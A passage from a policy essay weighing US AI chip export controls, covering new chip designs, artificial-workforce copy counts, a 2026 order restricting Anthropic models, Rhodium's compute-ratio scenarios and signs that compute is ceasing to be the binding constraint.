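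One reason for scepticism is that developers choose algorithms that run well on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia designs its processors for those algorithms, so a new chip has to beat the two in combination. Another is that compute-in-memory was prominent at the conference partly because companies don't want to publish details of high-bandwidth memory, which matters more commercially.

A different kind of chip would probably spread more slowly than a new algorithm, because somebody has to design it, raise yields and build factories. American officials would have years to rewrite the rules. They would need to do so because BIS measures how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory, and a chip that calculates inside its memory might move very little data and so fall below the limit while doing a great deal of useful work.

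Which countries benefited would depend on how the new chips were made. If they needed the most advanced manufacturing processes, equipment controls would still hold China back. If they worked well on older processes, China could make them with tools it already has, and access to equipment would no longer be a chokepoint.

### Would the most copies still win?

Defenders of the controls have a good argument that chips would still matter if a human-level AI could run on just one, because the country with the most chips could run the most copies.

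Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the United States about seven times as many. If each artificial worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 provides, China could run about 2 million of them and the United States about 14 million. The controls would then matter more than they do now, because each H100 they kept out of China would reduce its artificial workforce by one.

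Seven times the workers might produce nearly seven times the output in ordinary office work or software, but research gains less because people working on the same problem duplicate each other's efforts. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a side with seven times as many researchers progresses only 2.6 times as fast, and less if everyone is waiting for physical experiments.

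The reply mostly fails for the most dangerous uses. An AI that can design a deadly virus is dangerous even if somebody else has a million better ones. Byrnes makes this point about governments that hope to protect themselves with superior AI, arguing that they might not use it well, just as they have failed to ban risky research on viruses.

The advantage in copies also depends on how much hardware each copy needs. If one copy needs a data-centre chip, export controls limit how many copies China can run. If a gaming PC is enough, China can also use its consumer hardware, which the controls largely do not restrict.

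### Where the chokepoint would move

If a method mattered more than chips, governments would try to protect the method. The United States classifies sensitive nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act and could try the same with AI. But the US Constitution protects research papers as speech, so officials might have to persuade courts to block publication in advance. Secrecy also helps only if Americans find the method first. As Fogelson and colleagues note, keeping methods secret slows followers, but they still eventually catch up on measures that have a maximum, as long as some progress remains public.

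Governments could also restrict what people work on. Since 2022, BIS has required Americans to get a licence before helping China's advanced chip factories, and it could apply a similar rule to AI researchers. That would have little effect on researchers who already work in China, and American laboratories would have to keep their many foreign employees from the work they do now.

The US government has already tried controlling access to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that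 limit Fable 5's use for hacking, but it called the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

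The order worked far faster than any chip rule, and it may briefly have withheld something that rivals lacked. Five weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. In British and American government tests described by Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 never gained full control of a browser engine in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. But Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of its release, and no American order can withdraw published weights.

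Controlling models also has less obvious drawbacks. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few vetted organisations under government pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the unpublished framework the administration completed in August is voluntary only in name. A foreign government that has lost access once has a good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

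### Choosing without knowing

Officials have to set chip policy before they know whether compute will keep binding.

| | Compute is the binding constraint | Compute no longer binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls kept** | The US keeps more of its lead but loses sales | The US loses sales and strengthens Huawei, and gets little in return |
| **Controls relaxed** | The US gains sales but may lose its lead | The US gains sales and needs other defences |

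Keeping the controls costs sales in both columns, so they are worth keeping if

p × L > S,

where p is the probability that compute binds, L is the cost of a lost lead and S is the cost of lost sales and a stronger Huawei. If a lost lead would be four times as costly, the controls make sense as long as p is above 25 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of L, and most of the political argument is really about its size.

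S includes more than Nvidia's revenue. American Action Forum adds the cost of complying with the rules, and notes that foreign suppliers have filled gaps where their own governments' rules were looser. But Huawei is still small. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, at most about 2 per cent of the American side's production.

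The January 2026 rule on the H200 moved policy towards the lower row, and the November rule moved it back up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the January rule as a notable loosening of controls on chips just below the frontier.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two paths for US policy. On the transactional path, Chinese companies may rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. On the strict path, the US government enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of how many times more compute the US would have than China. The months in brackets are the lag each ratio implies if effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

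| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (9 months) | 5 times (8 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
| Strict | 12 times (12 months) | 17 times (14 months) | 5 times (8 months) |

Strict enforcement adds nearly three months to China's lag in 2027. By 2030 it could add six months or hardly anything, depending on whether it also speeds up Chinese chipmaking, as Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls say it would. If Chinese factories would do well under strict rules but struggle without them, the US would end up with a fivefold lead either way, and would have given up chip sales in exchange for a larger lead in the years before 2030.

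Those years could still be decisive. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls as believing that the US has a limited window, because AI may soon build its own successors without human help. If progress stays gradual, a few months in 2027 would matter much less. Rhodium itself expects Washington to fear Chinese retaliation and be unable to commit to either path.

Keeping export controls too long is easier to correct than relaxing them too soon. Washington can lift a ban within weeks, though some customers will have moved to Huawei by then. It can't take back chips that Chinese companies have already installed, and those chips keep working for years. This is a reason to relax controls slowly while the evidence is unclear.

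### Early signs that compute is ceasing to bind

Chinese models that nearly match American ones are not enough. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models. A sevenfold gap in compute normally implies a lag of less than a year, so that combination is possible even if compute still binds. These would be better signs:

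- **Larger runs stop helping.** A leading developer uses several times more compute and gets no better results on hard new tests, including long tasks. Old tests are useless for this because models are already near the maximum score.
- **The lag stays short while the compute gap widens.** If strict enforcement took the gap to 12 times and Chinese models still trailed by five months in 2028, better methods would have to be making up the difference, unless smuggling or copying explained it.
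- **A small group reaches the frontier.** A university or start-up matches the best models of the day on a few hundred chips, without training on anyone's outputs or starting from a large company's open-weight model.
- **Chips sit idle.** When OpenAI freed some of its chips in August 2026, researchers filled most of them again within days. If they left them empty, they would have run out of experiments worth doing.
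- **Chinese companies stop going to such trouble for chips.** The Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Complaints are cheap, so it would mean more if these companies stopped paying extra for smuggled and rented hardware.
- **A new method learns from far less data.** A program that picked up language from roughly as many words as a child hears would be worth taking seriously even if it were worse than today's models at everything else.

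Falling investment would be harder to interpret, since AI companies could run out of money while compute was still scarce. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites. Compute would still limit what they could train, but watching for large clusters would stop working.

Most of these signs would appear gradually if returns diminished or chips changed. But Byrnes's scenario might give almost no warning, because he thinks a single training run could take the new kind of AI from a curiosity to something more capable than any person.
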